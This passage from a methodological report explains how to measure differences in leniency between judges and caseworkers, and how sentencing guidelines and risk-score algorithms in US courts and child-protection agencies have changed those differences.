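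To see how it can fail, suppose that half the judges have light caseloads and a weight of 0.5, and half have heavy caseloads and a weight of 0.9. Both groups have the same average and spread of strictness and the same average override rate. Among the busy judges, each extra point of strictness goes with one extra point of overrides, but among the less busy judges, strictness is unrelated to overrides. A regression on true strictness would give a slope of 0.5. Shrinkage pulls the estimates for the less busy judges closer to the average, so those judges count for less in the regression, and the slope becomes 0.9/(0.5 + 0.9), or 0.64.

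Chen and colleagues recommend an older correction, which subtracts the noise from the denominator of the slope:

slope = Cov(Y, p̂) / (Var(p̂) − average s_j²)

This correction gives the right answer, 0.5, in this example. It requires the noise in leniency to be unrelated to the outcome, which is reasonable if the two come from different cases. When they come from the same cases, a researcher can use the average of the judge's other cases (the leave-one-out average) as an instrument. Chen and colleagues also prove that, in large samples, no other well-behaved estimator improves on this correction without stronger assumptions, so a more elaborate shrinkage model won't solve the problem.

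This matters more in some settings than in others. In one simulation, based on economic mobility in 10,058 US neighbourhoods, the regression on shrunken estimates had a mean squared error about 78 times that of the older correction. Another analysis covered 4,615 patent examiners and measured leniency by the change in the number of claims between application and grant. The estimated effect on later citations was 2.9 with no correction, 5.7 with shrinkage and 4.3 with the older correction. The standard error of the last figure is 2.2, so the gap between 5.7 and 4.3 could be due to chance. For patent litigation, and in a separate study of teachers, the two methods gave similar results. Shrinkage is therefore not always far wrong, but the older correction is no harder to calculate and doesn't depend on the doubtful assumption.

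### Negative estimates and wide margins

The corrected variance can be negative. If the 50 judges were identical and each had 100 cases, the plug-in variance would fall below 24 about half the time, and subtracting 24 would then give a negative estimate. A true variance can't be negative, so Lum and colleagues follow the usual practice of replacing negative estimates with zero.

Replacing a negative variance estimate with zero is harmless for a single published figure but biases averages upward. If many courts had identical judges and each replaced its negative estimates with zero, only the positive errors would remain. The average variance would be about 1.9 squared points, which corresponds to a spread of 1.4 points when the true spread is zero. Analysts who want to average courts or compare periods should keep the negative estimates.

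An estimate of zero also doesn't show that the judges are equally lenient. *Orthogonal factorial designs for trials of therapist-delivered interventions* (2026) reports that the estimated variance between therapists was zero in a large proportion of its simulated trials. With few cases per decider, the estimate may be zero only because there is too much noise to detect the differences.

Walters gives a standard error for the estimated variance, which with equal caseloads is √(2/J) × (σ̂² + s²). For the 50 judges, it is 7.4 squared points before the algorithm and 6.6 after. This formula treats the judges as a sample from a larger population. An office that only wants to describe its own 50 judges has less uncertainty, because only the cases are a sample. The variance of the estimate is then about (4σ²s² + 2s⁴)/J, and the standard errors are 5.5 before the algorithm and 6.3 after.

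The estimated fall in the variance is 25 − 9 = 16, with a standard error of 8.4 and a 95% confidence interval from about −0.4 to 32.4. The data do not quite rule out zero change, even though the spread really did fall by 40% and the analyst has 15,000 cases and has made no mistakes. This seriously limits what a single court can learn from old records. More cases per judge would narrow the interval, and an office can plan for them before it introduces an algorithm.

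With few deciders, the interval is also lopsided, because the estimate depends on a small number of squared deviations. Suppose an office has five judges with 200 cases each and the same plug-in variance of 37, this time calculated by dividing by J − 1. If the judges' leniencies follow a bell curve, the 95% interval for the true standard deviation runs from about 1 to 17 points. Adding and subtracting two standard errors would understate how large the spread could be.

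Resampling doesn't automatically solve this. In a *bootstrap*, the analyst draws new samples from each judge's existing cases, repeats the estimate many times and uses the range of results as an interval. Each redraw adds noise to the noise already in the data. For the 50 judges, the variance between resampled rates is 25 + 12 + 12 = 49. Subtracting 12 as usual leaves 37, so the interval centres on the plug-in variance the correction was meant to replace.

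Lum and colleagues simulated 100 groups of 50 people with identical true rates. The 95% bootstrap intervals for the corrected variance didn't contain the true value of zero in any of 1,000 runs. They propose a double correction, which subtracts both layers of noise from each resampled estimate:

2p(1 − p)/n − p(1 − p)/n²

With this change the intervals contained the truth 99.7% of the time. When the groups truly differed, coverage rose from 68% to 95%.

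### Judges who change over time

All these methods treat a judge's leniency as fixed within the period under study, but a judge may become stricter after a well-publicized crime or more lenient with experience. Suppose that in any one year the variance between judges is 25, of which 16 reflects lasting differences and 9 reflects differences that last only for that year. If an analyst pools two years, the yearly differences partly average out, and the variance falls to 16 + 4.5 = 20.5. The spread, measured as the standard deviation, is about 4.5 points over two years and 5 points over one. A comparison of two years before an algorithm with one year after it would show an increase even if nothing had changed.

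The split-sample method can separate lasting differences between judges from temporary ones. If the analyst splits each judge's cases at random within a year, both halves share that year's habits, and the covariance between them is 25. If one half comes from the first year and the other from the second, the covariance is 16. The difference of 9 measures drift.

The same comparison shows whether the judges who were lenient before an algorithm are still the lenient ones afterwards. Here, too, noise distorts the raw figures, this time by lowering the correlation. With 200 cases per judge in each year, the observed rates for the two years would have a correlation of 16/37, or 0.43, while the true correlation is 16/25, or 0.64. Kline and colleagues found a larger gap between the raw correlation (0.54) and the corrected one (0.89) when they compared firms' effects on the pay of older and younger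 workers. They could still reject the hypothesis that the two sets of effects were identical.

In Veneto, firms' effects on pay seem to have been quite stable, since six years of data gave almost the same corrected variance as two observations per worker. But judges who have just started to receive advice from an algorithm may keep changing their habits for months as they learn when to trust it. A single figure for the first year would then blend the early months with the later ones.

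### A procedure for the analyst

1. Define the pools of judges who could have received the same cases, and choose periods of equal length before and after the algorithm. Attribute each case to the judge first assigned to it.
2. Keep the judges who served in both periods and had at least two shifts in each. Then check whether including the others changes the result, since new judges can alter the spread without anyone changing their habits.
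3. Estimate the decider effects with controls for office and period, and calculate the variance with a leave-out estimator that omits whole shifts.
4. Repeat the estimate with many random splits that keep shifts together. If the two methods give clearly different answers, look for an error in the controls or the standard errors.
5. Calculate the change in the variance and its confidence interval, keeping any negative estimates. Convert to percentage points only at the end.
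6. Calculate the covariance between the two periods to see whether the same judges are still the lenient ones.
7. Publish the average release rate and the number of cases per judge next to the spread, because a spread in percentage points tends to shrink as release rates approach 0% or 100%. Use shrunken estimates only for statements about individual judges.

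## Evidence from sentencing guidelines

The US federal courts have the longest record of how differences between judges' sentences change when a formula constrains the judges and when that constraint later loosens. The formula was a public rule book written by a commission, not a learned model, and it prescribed sentences instead of predicting how defendants would behave.

Until 1987, a federal judge could choose almost any sentence up to the statutory maximum, and appeal courts had almost no power to review the choice. The Sentencing Guidelines took effect that November. They required judges to score the offence and the defendant's criminal record, then look up the sentencing range in a table of 258 boxes. The top of each range is about 25% above the bottom, as in 63 to 78 months. Judges could go outside the range only if the prosecutor asked for a lower sentence because the defendant had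 helped in a case against someone else, or if the case had an important feature that the Guidelines didn't adequately cover. By the mid-1990s, judges were giving lower sentences at the prosecutor's request in nearly 20% of cases and leaving the range for the second reason in 10–12%.

### Two typical judges, before and after 1987

In *Measuring Interjudge Sentencing Disparity*, Anderson, Kling and Stith (1999) studied 77,201 cases that 26 federal court offices handled between 1981 and 1993. They kept only offices where each judge's mix of offences was consistent with random assignment, and they asked court clerks how assignment worked. In some districts the clerks drew judges' names from a deck of cards. Because courts assign cases rather than convictions, they counted acquittals and dismissals as sentences of zero months.

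Their model has two levels. Each judge has a true average sentence, which varies around the office's average with a standard deviation of σ on a logarithmic scale. Individual sentences then vary around the judge's average, with many zeros and a few very long terms. Because the model fits both levels at once, it attributes to judges only the differences that go beyond the ordinary scatter of sentences, and this removes the sampling error. The expected gap between two judges, as a share of the average sentence, is

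2 × [2Φ(σ/√2) − 1]

A σ of 0.15 gives a gap of 17%, which is the estimate for 1986–87. Without the correction, the gap would have been about 31%, and even identical judges would have appeared to differ by about 24%.

In 1988–93, the gap was 11%. Measured in months, it fell proportionally less, from 4.9 to 3.9, because the average sentence rose from 29 months to 35. The estimated fall is about three times its standard error.

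Following the same judges over time gives less consistent results. Anderson and colleagues estimate that the gap between them fell from 18% in 1986–87 to 8% in 1988–89. When they skip 1988 as a transition year and use 1989–90 instead, the gap falls only from 17% to 13%, a drop that could be due to chance.

It is also unclear how much of the change the Guidelines caused. The gap was already smaller among cases filed in 1988 and 1989, although judges sentenced only about half of these under the Guidelines, which didn't apply to crimes committed before they took effect. Anderson and colleagues suspect that the severe mandatory minimum sentences Congress passed for drug offences in 1986 contributed substantially. A change in the mix of offences doesn't seem to explain the fall, since the gap still narrows when they hold the mix constant.

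The figures also describe the sentences judges announced, not the time people served. Before the reform, parole officials decided when to release prisoners, using their own grid, which may already have evened out some of the differences between judges. The law that created the Guidelines also abolished parole, so the gap in time served may have fallen by less than the gap in announced sentences.

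*Effect of the Federal Sentencing Guidelines on Interjudge Sentencing Disparity* (Hofer, Blackwell and Ruback, 1999) found that the share of variation in sentences explained by the judge's identity fell from 2.32% in 1984–85 to 1.24% in 1994–95. (Anderson and colleagues, who cite an earlier manuscript, give the later figure as 1.08%.) A share of 2.32% implies a standard deviation between judges about 15% as large as that of all sentences, which is not trivial.

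But the share of variation in sentences that judges explain can fall without any change in the judges. In the data of Anderson and colleagues, the standard deviation of all sentences rose from 57 months in 1986–87 to 67 in 1992–93. With that increase, judges would explain 28% less of the variation even if they differed by as many months as before. The share also depends on how many cases each judge has, because it includes sampling error unless researchers remove it. According to Anderson and colleagues, only three of the 13 districts in this study and two others appeared to assign cases at random throughout. The results of Hofer and colleagues are therefore better evidence for the direction of the change than for its size.

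### When the rules became advice

In *United States v. Booker* (2005), the Supreme Court held that the Guidelines violated the right to a jury trial, because they required judges to raise sentences based on facts that no jury had found. To remedy this, the Court made the Guidelines advisory. Judges must still calculate the range and consider it, but they may sentence outside it. In December 2007, the Court ruled that appeal courts could overturn such sentences only for an abuse of discretion (*Gall*), and that judges could depart from a guideline because they disagreed with the policy behind it (*Kimbrough*).

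Yang (2014), in *Have Interjudge Sentencing Disparities Increased in an Advisory Guidelines Regime?*, linked almost 400,000 defendants to their judges and found that disparities had doubled since the Guidelines became advisory. An earlier version of the study, Yang (2013), uses 270,334 cases and shows when the increase happened. To remove sampling error, Yang estimates the noise from the variation among cases before the same judge, and attributes only the remaining variance to differences between judges. The table gives the resulting standard deviations within courthouses:

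| Period | Guidelines and appeals | Sentence length, all cases | Sentence length, no mandatory minimum charged | Rate of below-range sentences not based on a prosecutor's motion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2000–03 | Binding, deferential review | 2.6 months | 1.6 months | 4.3 points |
| 2003–05 | Binding, strict review | 4.0 | 3.2 | 3.2 |
| 2005–07 | Advisory, standard of review unsettled | 4.7 | 2.4 | 5.9 |
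| 2007–09 | Advisory, deferential review | 5.3 | 3.3 | 7.4 |

About half of the doubling, from 2.6 to 5.3 months, came before *Booker*, while the Guidelines were still binding and after Congress had told appeals courts to review departures more strictly. In cases without a mandatory minimum, the spread was almost the same at the end as just before *Booker*. The sentence-length data are therefore weak evidence that judges diverged because the Guidelines had become advisory.

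The last column is better evidence, because it concerns the choice that the Court's rulings affected most directly. The spread in below-range sentences was smallest under strict review and had more than doubled by 2007–09. Some of this increase was to be expected, because below-range sentences became more common and a spread in percentage points tends to grow as rates move away from zero. But if judges had differed only as much as before on the probit scale, even a rise in the average rate from 15% to 45% would have widened the spread by only about 70%.

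Yang compares defendants with the same offence level and criminal history, so the figures measure how judges respond to the recommended range, not how they arrive at it. If one judge tends to find that defendants sold smaller quantities of drugs, that judge starts from lower ranges, and the comparison omits this difference. The judge's total influence is probably larger than the table suggests.

Some of the increase came from judges appointed after *Booker*, who gave below-range sentences without a prosecutor's motion nearly 5 percentage points more often than colleagues in the same courthouse. Yang suggests that the range influenced them less because they had never worked under binding Guidelines. If so, a rule can keep judges' sentences similar for years after it stops being binding, and a study that ends soon after the change will miss part of the effect.

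### Thirty cities

The U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Intra-City Differences in Federal Sentencing Practices* (2019) extends the record to 2017, with 143,589 cases and 413 judges in 30 cities. For each case, the Commission calculated how far the sentence was from the bottom of the recommended range. A 39-month sentence where the range begins at 63 months counts as −38.1%. It then averaged these percentages for each judge and compared judges within each city:

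| Average across cities | 2005–07 | 2007–11 | 2011–17 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation between judges | 5.8 points | 7.7 | 8.3 |
| Gap between the highest and lowest judge | 18.2 points | 23.7 | 27.6 |

The Commission included only judges with at least 50 cases in a period, but it didn't correct for sampling error. This probably makes the increase look too small, because judges had more cases in the later periods. In Chicago, the average number of cases per judge rose from about 75 to 123, and the standard deviation between judges rose from 7.9 to 10.6 points. If the cases before a single judge have a standard deviation of 30 points, removing the sampling error changes the standard deviations between judges to about 7.1 and 10.3, an increase of 45% instead of 34%.

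The gap between the highest and lowest judge is less reliable. TRAC's *Equal Justice and Sentencing Practices Among Federal District Court Judges* points out that one might expect more dispersion in courthouses with more judges, and the number of Chicago judges in the study rose from 18 to 24. A single judge can also change the gap a lot. Without one outlier, Chicago's gap for 2011–17 shrinks from 49.5 points to 32.9.

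In Oklahoma City, by contrast, the standard deviation fell from 10.2 points to 2.7, although one unusual judge accounts for much of the first figure. The judges' average sentence moved further from the Guidelines, from 0.7% below the bottom of the range to 19.3% below it. The smaller spread therefore does not mean that the judges followed the Guidelines more closely.

### Did discretion move to prosecutors?

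The main objection to the 1990s success story is that the Guidelines may have moved discretion from judges to prosecutors rather than reduced it. Suppose one prosecutor would charge a defendant with an offense that carries ten years under the Guidelines, while another would choose a charge that carries five. Judges who are free to choose the sentence might all give this defendant seven years, whatever the charge. Judges who must follow the Guidelines would all give ten years for the first charge and five for the second. They would still agree with each other, but the sentence would depend on which prosecutor handled the case.

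Comparing judges can't reveal disparity between prosecutors, because random assignment gives every judge a similar mix of cases from each prosecutor. Anderson and colleagues define disparity as the variation that would result if the same offender went through every possible combination of officials. They measured only the part that comes from judges and warn that the Guidelines may have increased the disparity that comes from other officials.

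There is good evidence that prosecutors had this power and used it unevenly. Only they could request a reduced sentence in return for a defendant's help. Judges granted such reductions in less than 5% of cases in 1989 but nearly 20% by 1994. The 1994 rate was 8.5% in Connecticut, where a committee had to approve every request, and 49.3% in the Eastern District of Pennsylvania. Anderson and colleagues also cite a study by Ahmed Taha that found prosecutors filed less serious charges against the average defendant under the Guidelines, and defendants pleaded guilty to charges closer to those filed. Undercover agents gained influence too, because the amount of drugs they offer to buy or sell helps determine the sentence.

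Yang found that similar defendants' sentences varied much more between districts than between judges in the same courthouse. In 2007–09, the standard deviation was 11.3 months between districts and 5.3 months between judges. Leaving out cases with mandatory minimums more than halved the variation between districts. This fits the view that prosecutors have a large influence on sentences, but nobody assigns defendants to districts at random, so unrecorded differences between cases may explain some of the variation.

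Prosecutors can also affect the differences between judges. Courts assign cases at random, so each judge in a courthouse should get about the same share of defendants who face a mandatory minimum. Yang found that these shares differed, with a standard deviation of 2.3 points in 2000–03 and 3.5 in 2007–09, probably because prosecutors can add charges after they learn who the judge is. They may do so when they expect a lenient sentence. Part of the apparent judge effect would then be the prosecutor's response to the judge.

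It is uncertain how much uneven charging contributes to the spread between judges. Yang notes that the spread in sentence length is much smaller without mandatory minimum cases, and infers that uneven charging may cause a large part of the spread. But mandatory minimum cases carry longer sentences, so the same percentage difference between judges amounts to more months. The spread in below-range sentences in 2007–09 is 7.4 points with or without these cases.

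The Guidelines did constrain judges, whatever effect charging had. If differences between judges had fallen in the 1990s entirely because of charging, making the Guidelines advisory should have had little effect on those differences. But after the change, whether a defendant got a below-range sentence that no prosecutor had requested depended more on the judge. The Commission's study also found that differences between judges grew, even though it excluded cases where a mandatory minimum set the bottom of the range or the defendant got a reduction for helping prosecutors.

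This reply shows that binding rules reduced the judges' influence, but not that a defendant's sentence depended less on officials as a whole. To show that, researchers would need to compare prosecutors who could have received the same cases, as they already do for judges.

### From a rule book to an algorithm

The federal record is most relevant to algorithms that are hard to overrule. While the Guidelines were binding, a judge who sentenced outside the range without a good reason risked reversal on appeal. The Guidelines are now advisory, but they remain unusually strong because judges must start from the calculated range and appeals courts may presume that a sentence within it is reasonable.

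French judges have had much weaker advice on child support since 2010, when the Ministry of Justice published a reference table. It suggests a share of the paying parent's income, based on the number of children and how they divide their time between the parents. Judges may consult the table, but France's highest civil court ruled in 2013 that they must justify an award by the parents' means and the child's needs, not by the table itself. American judges, by contrast, have to begin with the formula. An office that introduces an algorithm should therefore record whether its advice is officially binding, what deciders must do to depart from it, and when those requirements change.

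The lesson about prosecutors also applies to algorithms. If judges closely follow a bail score that counts current charges, police and prosecutors gain influence over release. In a benefits office, whoever enters the applicant's details could gain influence in the same way. If cases are also randomly assigned to these people, an office can estimate the spread between them and check whether it grows as the spread between the final deciders shrinks.

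The size of the effect in the 1990s is a poor guide to the effect of a risk score. The Guidelines specified a narrow range of permitted sentences, so two judges who followed them couldn't differ by much. A risk score with no recommendation attached leaves judges free to differ about how much risk justifies jail. An advantage of the score for research is that people can check its predictions against what released defendants go on to do, whereas no later event can show whether 60 months was the right sentence.

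## Algorithm rollouts combined with decider effects

The Sentencing Guidelines became binding, and later advisory, in every federal court at the same time, so researchers had no unaffected courts to show how sentences would have changed anyway. Offices often adopt algorithms at different dates, in a *staggered rollout*, and those that have not yet adopted one can serve as the comparison group. Studies of courts in Kentucky and Virginia and of two child protection agencies have carried out parts of this design, but none compares a corrected spread in offices that had adopted an algorithm with the spread in offices that had not yet done so.

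### Comparing changes in the spread

For each office, the analyst estimates the corrected variance between deciders in a period before adoption and in an equally long period afterwards. The analyst then subtracts the change over the same dates in offices that are still waiting:

effect on the spread = (σ²_after − σ²_before in adopting offices) − (σ²_after − σ²_before in waiting offices)

This is a *difference-in-differences*. Rollout studies usually apply it to an average, such as the release rate, but it also works for a variance. The offices don't need to have similar defendants, because each variance measures differences only among colleagues who could have received the same cases.

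Here is an invented example with three courthouses of 50 judges each. North adopts an algorithm at the start of year 2, South adopts it at the start of year 3, and West doesn't adopt it at all. The corrected variances, in squared percentage points, are:

| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| North | 36 | 20 | 12 |
| South | 30 | 27 | 11 |
| West | 33 | 30 | 27 |

From year 1 to year 2, the variance fell by 16 in North and by 3 in each of the other two courthouses, perhaps because all the judges in the state took the same training course. The algorithm's estimated effect on North's variance is therefore −13. North's standard deviation fell from 6.0 points to 4.5, and without the algorithm it would have been about 5.7.

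This estimate assumes *parallel trends*, meaning that without the algorithm, North's variance would have changed by as much as the others did. Data from earlier years can show whether the courthouses' variances used to change by similar amounts. But whether the assumption holds also depends on whether changes are measured in absolute or percentage terms. If a training course shrinks every judge's personal tendency by 10%, the variance falls by 19% everywhere, which is 6.8 in a courthouse that starts at 36 and 5.7 in one that starts at 30. It is safer to compare offices that start with similar variances, and to check the ratios as well. In the example, differences and ratios both imply that the algorithm removed about 39% of the variance that would have remained. Ratios are not useful when a corrected variance is close to zero or negative.

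The estimate of −13 is also imprecise. If each judge hears 200 cases a year and releases about 60% of defendants, its standard error is about 10, so the data are consistent with the algorithm having no effect. With ten courthouses in each group instead of one, the standard error would be about 3. More courthouses would also help separate the algorithm's effect from the effects of other changes at a courthouse, which the standard error doesn't account for. For example, if North's new chief judge arrived in the same month as the algorithm, we couldn't tell which of them made the difference from one adopting courthouse.

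### Offices that already use the algorithm

In year 3, South's variance falls by 16 and West's by 3, which again gives an effect of −13. If the analyst used North as the comparison instead, the estimated effect in South would be only −8, because North's variance also fell by 8 that year. North is a poor control because its judges were still adjusting to the algorithm, so the analyst would be subtracting part of the effect they wanted to measure.

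The error can also go the other way. If North's judges had lost interest in the algorithm and their variance had risen from 20 to 25, the same comparison would give −21. A standard regression with an indicator for each office and each year can include such comparisons without the analyst noticing, because it uses every office whose status didn't change that year as a control. The analyst should instead use only offices that haven't yet adopted the algorithm as controls. None remain once the last office adopts it, so the design can measure long-term effects only if some offices wait a long time.

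### Why absolute values don't work

Testing whether the average absolute size of judges' estimated decider effects falls after adoption can give misleading results. Sampling error makes this average too large, and a comparison office doesn't reliably cancel the excess.

In this example, the true variance of judges' effects is 36 in one courthouse and 4 in another. Nothing about the judges changes, but caseloads in both courthouses fall from 200 to 100, which raises the sampling variance from 12 to 24. If the true effects and sampling errors are normally distributed, the average absolute estimated effect rises from 5.5 to 6.2 points in the first courthouse and from 3.2 to 4.2 in the second. If the first courthouse had just adopted an algorithm, an analyst comparing the two increases would wrongly conclude that the algorithm reduced differences between judges by about 0.4 points.

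The plug-in variance would give the right answer here because it rises by 12 in both courthouses. It would give the wrong answer if only the adopting courthouse's caseload changed, which is quite likely if the algorithm speeds up decisions. The corrected variance gives the right answer in both situations.

### Turnover, learning and case mix

Staff turnover can also change the spread. If two of North's judges, each 15 points stricter than average, retire because they dislike the new system and two average judges replace them, the variance falls from 36 to about 27 even though no judge has become more or less strict. Comparing only the judges who served in both periods avoids this problem, but it leaves out those who learned the job with the algorithm and may depend on it most.

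The measured effect of an algorithm may depend on timing because deciders learn how to use it. Separate estimates for each half-year since adoption can show whether the effect is growing or fading, but each estimate uses fewer cases. Deciders' training can also start before the official launch, so the last months before launch may not be a clean baseline.

Changes in the caseload are harder to deal with. If the algorithm uses only old records, researchers can calculate the score each earlier case would have received. They can then compare the spread at the same scores before and after the rollout, giving each score the same weight in both periods. This comparison still doesn't account for changes in facts that the score leaves out.

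### Compression or reshuffling

North's variance could have fallen from 36 to 20 because every judge moved about a quarter of the way towards the average. This is compression, and the strictest judge is still the strictest. But the old differences might also have almost disappeared while new ones arose between judges who follow the algorithm and judges who ignore it. The correlation between judges' effects before and after adoption distinguishes these:

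correlation = Cov(effect before, effect after) / (σ_before × σ_after)

The correlation must use the corrected standard deviations for both periods. If the covariance is 24, the correlation is 24/√(36 × 20), or 0.89. Differences carried over from before the rollout then account for 24²/36 = 16 of the 20 squared points that remain, and new differences account for the other 4. If the covariance is 6, the correlation is 0.22, and old differences account for only 1 of the 20.

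Judges' habits drift even without an algorithm, so a low correlation in North is weak evidence of an algorithm effect until the analyst compares it with the correlation for South and West over the same years. The comparison is worth making even if the spread hasn't changed. If a courthouse has a variance of 36 in both years but a correlation of 0.2, which judges are strict has changed a lot, yet an analyst who studied only the spread would find no effect.

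### Bail recommendations in Kentucky

Kentucky judges had risk scores before they had recommendations, so the effect of the recommendations can be studied separately. *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025) uses about 131,000 initial bail decisions from March 2011 to June 2013. A court officer scored each defendant from 0 to 24 with a checklist, mostly about criminal history, and could tell the judge over the phone whether the risk was low, moderate or high. In June 2011, a new state law introduced a recommendation of release without money bail for everyone scoring below 14. The scoring didn't change, and a judge could override the recommendation by giving a reason as short as "flight risk".

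About 90% of cases qualified for the recommendation, but before the law, judges had set this lenient kind of bail in only 32% of all cases. Albright compares the change in low- and moderate-risk cases with the change in high-risk cases, which had no recommendation. Lenient bail rose by 15 percentage points from a baseline of 31%.

This may overstate the effect of the recommendation, since the law also required judges to consider the risk level, which had been optional. Albright therefore compares defendants just below and just above the cutoff. After the law, those just below were 12.7 percentage points more likely to get lenient bail. The gap was already 6.5 points before the law, partly because judges heard "moderate" for one group and "high" for the other. The recommendation could therefore have added at most 6.2 points.

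Albright estimates the recommendation's minimum effect using the cutoff between low and moderate risk, where the label changes but the recommendation doesn't. The gap there was 7.9 points before the law and 9.9 after, which suggests that judges had already been hearing the risk level in about 80% of cases. Adjusting for the other 20% gives a minimum effect of 4.6 points. Since 16% of defendants with a score of 14 got lenient bail, the recommendation raised leniency by 30–40% in these marginal cases.

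Albright thinks the recommendation worked by shielding judges from blame. One piece of evidence is that lenient bail also rose by about 15 points for people charged with misdemeanours who had no risk factors. Judges must already have known these people were low-risk, so they were probably not responding mainly to new information. But the rise could also have occurred because judges felt they should follow the legislature's advice or found it easier not to give a reason.

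An earlier version of the paper, Albright (2024), finds that the response differed by race. Before the law, Black and white defendants with low or moderate scores received lenient bail at similar rates. The recommendation raised the rate by 17.5 percentage points for white defendants and 9.4 for Black defendants. When Albright allows each judge to respond differently, about three quarters of this gap disappears, and the rest is no longer statistically significant. Most of the gap arose because judges with more Black defendants responded less to the recommendation, not because individual judges treated the two groups differently.

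Among the 114 judges with at least 50 decisions both before and after the law, a judge's response was 4.1 points smaller for every 10-point increase in the share of their defendants who were Black. A judge with a 30% share would therefore respond about 10 points less than one with a 5% share. Experience or local politics might explain this pattern just as well as race does. The same recommendation changed some judges' decisions much more than others', which can widen the spread between judges.

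These results are average effects and differences in response, so they don't show whether Kentucky's judges became more alike overall. Many judges also worked in different counties and could not have received each other's cases. Following each judge over time removes lasting differences between counties, but the estimated responses still contain sampling error, which makes the judges' responses look more varied than they were. This error doesn't bias the estimated relationship between judges' responses and defendants' race, because the response is the outcome in that regression.

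The law took effect across the state at once, so no later-adopting courts could serve as a comparison. Researchers could instead compare the spread in cases that got the recommendation with the spread in high-risk cases that didn't. They would have little data from before the law, since Albright's study period begins less than three months earlier. If cases arrived evenly, the 114 judges would have averaged only about 11 high-risk cases each in those months, and the sampling error in a judge's rate would have a standard deviation of about 11 percentage points. A longer baseline would help, but Kentucky changed its scoring in March 2011, so researchers would have to rescore the older cases.

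### Risk scores at sentencing in Virginia

Individual cases can change a lot even when the average effect is zero. In the early 2000s, Virginia added risk scores to its sentencing guidelines, partly to keep low-risk people convicted of nonviolent felonies out of jail and prison. *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2019) compares defendants just on either side of the cutoff for a recommendation against incarceration. Those who barely qualified were 6 percentage points less likely to be incarcerated, and their sentences were about 23% shorter.

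Stevenson and Doleac then compare all eligible defendants with defendants the policy didn't cover, before and after it began. The net effect on incarceration and sentence length for nonviolent offenders was close to zero, and the estimate was precise. Judges gave longer sentences to people with high scores and shorter ones to people with low scores, which roughly cancelled out. They find no robust evidence that these changes in sentencing reduced reoffending.

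Judges still used a lot of discretion. Fewer than half of the people recommended for diversion from jail or prison were diverted. The score counted youth as a major risk factor, but judges have traditionally treated it as a reason for leniency. If judges had followed all the recommendations, the chance of incarceration for defendants under 23 would have risen by 15 percentage points relative to older defendants. It actually rose by 4. If most judges share this reluctance to jail young people, it adds little to the differences between judges' decisions.

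Stevenson and Doleac don't estimate that spread, but they measure how much individual judges responded at the cutoff. Racial disparities didn't clearly change statewide, but they grew in the courts where the low-risk recommendation seemed to have the most influence. Because the estimates are noisy, some of the judges who appear most responsive will appear so only by chance, and the true contrast between courts could be larger or smaller than it looks. An office could use the same judge-by-judge estimates, corrected for noise, to calculate how much its judges vary in their reliance on the advice, which would help explain any change in the spread.

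Judges also appeared to use the scores less over time, so a court that had used them for several years would have been a poor comparison for one just starting to use them.

### Scores in the morning but not the afternoon

*Predictive Algorithms in the Frontlines of the Administrative State* (Haim and Vaithianathan, 2026) studies a large county in the western United States, where small teams meet for an hour in the morning or afternoon to decide which reports of child abuse or neglect to investigate, or *screen in*. From December 2021, because of a fault in the case management system, morning teams could see a risk score from 1 to 20 and afternoon teams could not. This allows a comparison of decisions made with and without the score in the same agency. The paper uses about 130,000 records from 2020 to 2023, each covering one child in one report.

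Haim and Vaithianathan find that access to the score modestly reduced screening in for low-risk reports, and that the effects faded over time. But the design is weaker than it sounds. The main regressions use either 6,845 or about 22,800 of the records. Timestamps were unreliable, so they couldn't separate morning from afternoon sessions throughout the period before the launch. They describe a difference-in-differences estimator but also say that this problem made one impossible.

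That matters because the sessions may have differed even without the tool. After the launch, morning teams screened in 48% of reports and afternoon teams 37%, although the average risk score was the same. If the tool mostly reduced investigations, one would expect the opposite.

The results also depend on the definition of exposure to the score. Comparing reports by whether the team used the score implies that low- and medium-risk reports were about 9 points less likely to be screened in when it did. Comparing them by whether the score was available implies that availability lowered the screen-in rate by about 4 points for low-risk reports and no more than 2 for medium-risk ones, and raised it by about 5 for high-risk ones. The comparison by availability is the better guide because teams chose whether to use the score, but it still relies on the uncertain comparison between sessions.

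Haim and Vaithianathan conclude that such tools can reduce inconsistent decisions, but they measure how well decisions match the score, not how well supervisors match each other. They control for differences between team supervisors and don't compare the size of these differences before and after the launch.

Their regressions do allow a rough estimate of how much supervisors' screening rates differed over the whole period. Adding an indicator for each lead supervisor raises the adjusted share of variation in screening decisions explained from 1.5% to 3.0%. If this increase came entirely from the supervisors, their screening rates would have a standard deviation of about 6 percentage points. The true figure is probably lower, because siblings in the same report usually get the same decision and supervisors sign up for their own sessions. Repeating the calculation for each period, with those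 problems corrected, would show whether the supervisors became more alike.

### Allegheny County before and after

The rollout in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, comes closest to a direct test because consistency between deciders was one of its official aims. The county's Department of Human Services introduced the Allegheny Family Screening Tool for its child maltreatment hotline in August 2016. According to the department, hotline workers had previously screened in almost half of the lowest-risk cases and screened out a quarter of the highest-risk ones. The tool shows workers a score from 1 to 20, and the highest scores trigger a default decision to investigate, which a supervisor can override.

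Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince (2019), in *Impact Evaluation of a Predictive Risk Modeling Tool*, compare about 31,000 children reported before the tool was introduced with about 34,000 reported afterwards. In the later group, investigations more often led to further action or a new report within 60 days, which they count as greater accuracy, but this improvement partly faded. Among 11 hotline workers who handled many reports in both periods, they find no significant change in how much the workers differed in accuracy or in the share of reports they screened in.

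The tool may still have changed how much the workers differed. The same 11 people handled about 1,060 reports each over the following three years, or roughly 500 in 18 months. Suppose the true variance of their screening rates had halved, from 25 squared points to 12.5. With 500 reports each before and after, the standard error of the change would be about 8.5, so a study would fail to detect a fall of this size more often than not. Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince also warn that the sample was probably too small, especially for comparisons by age and race.

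There was also no comparison county to show what would have happened without the tool. The department changed other rules at the same time. For example, it had required a visit before the screening decision if a child under 7 was in the home, and it lowered that age to 4. Some reports, mainly of abuse rather than neglect, bypass the tool because state law requires an investigation. These reports can't serve as a comparison for the spread because workers have no choice about whether to investigate them.

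Cases decided before an algorithm's rollout can serve as a comparison for later outcomes. *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems* (Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, 2026) uses them to study how often children were removed from home, and also calculates scores for reports made before the tool existed. Before the rollout, the county was 11 percentage points more likely to investigate a report about a Black child than one about a white child. The tool reduced this gap by 3.3 points, mostly among high-risk reports, where the default applied. It reduced the gap in home removals by about 1.7 points, or nearly half.

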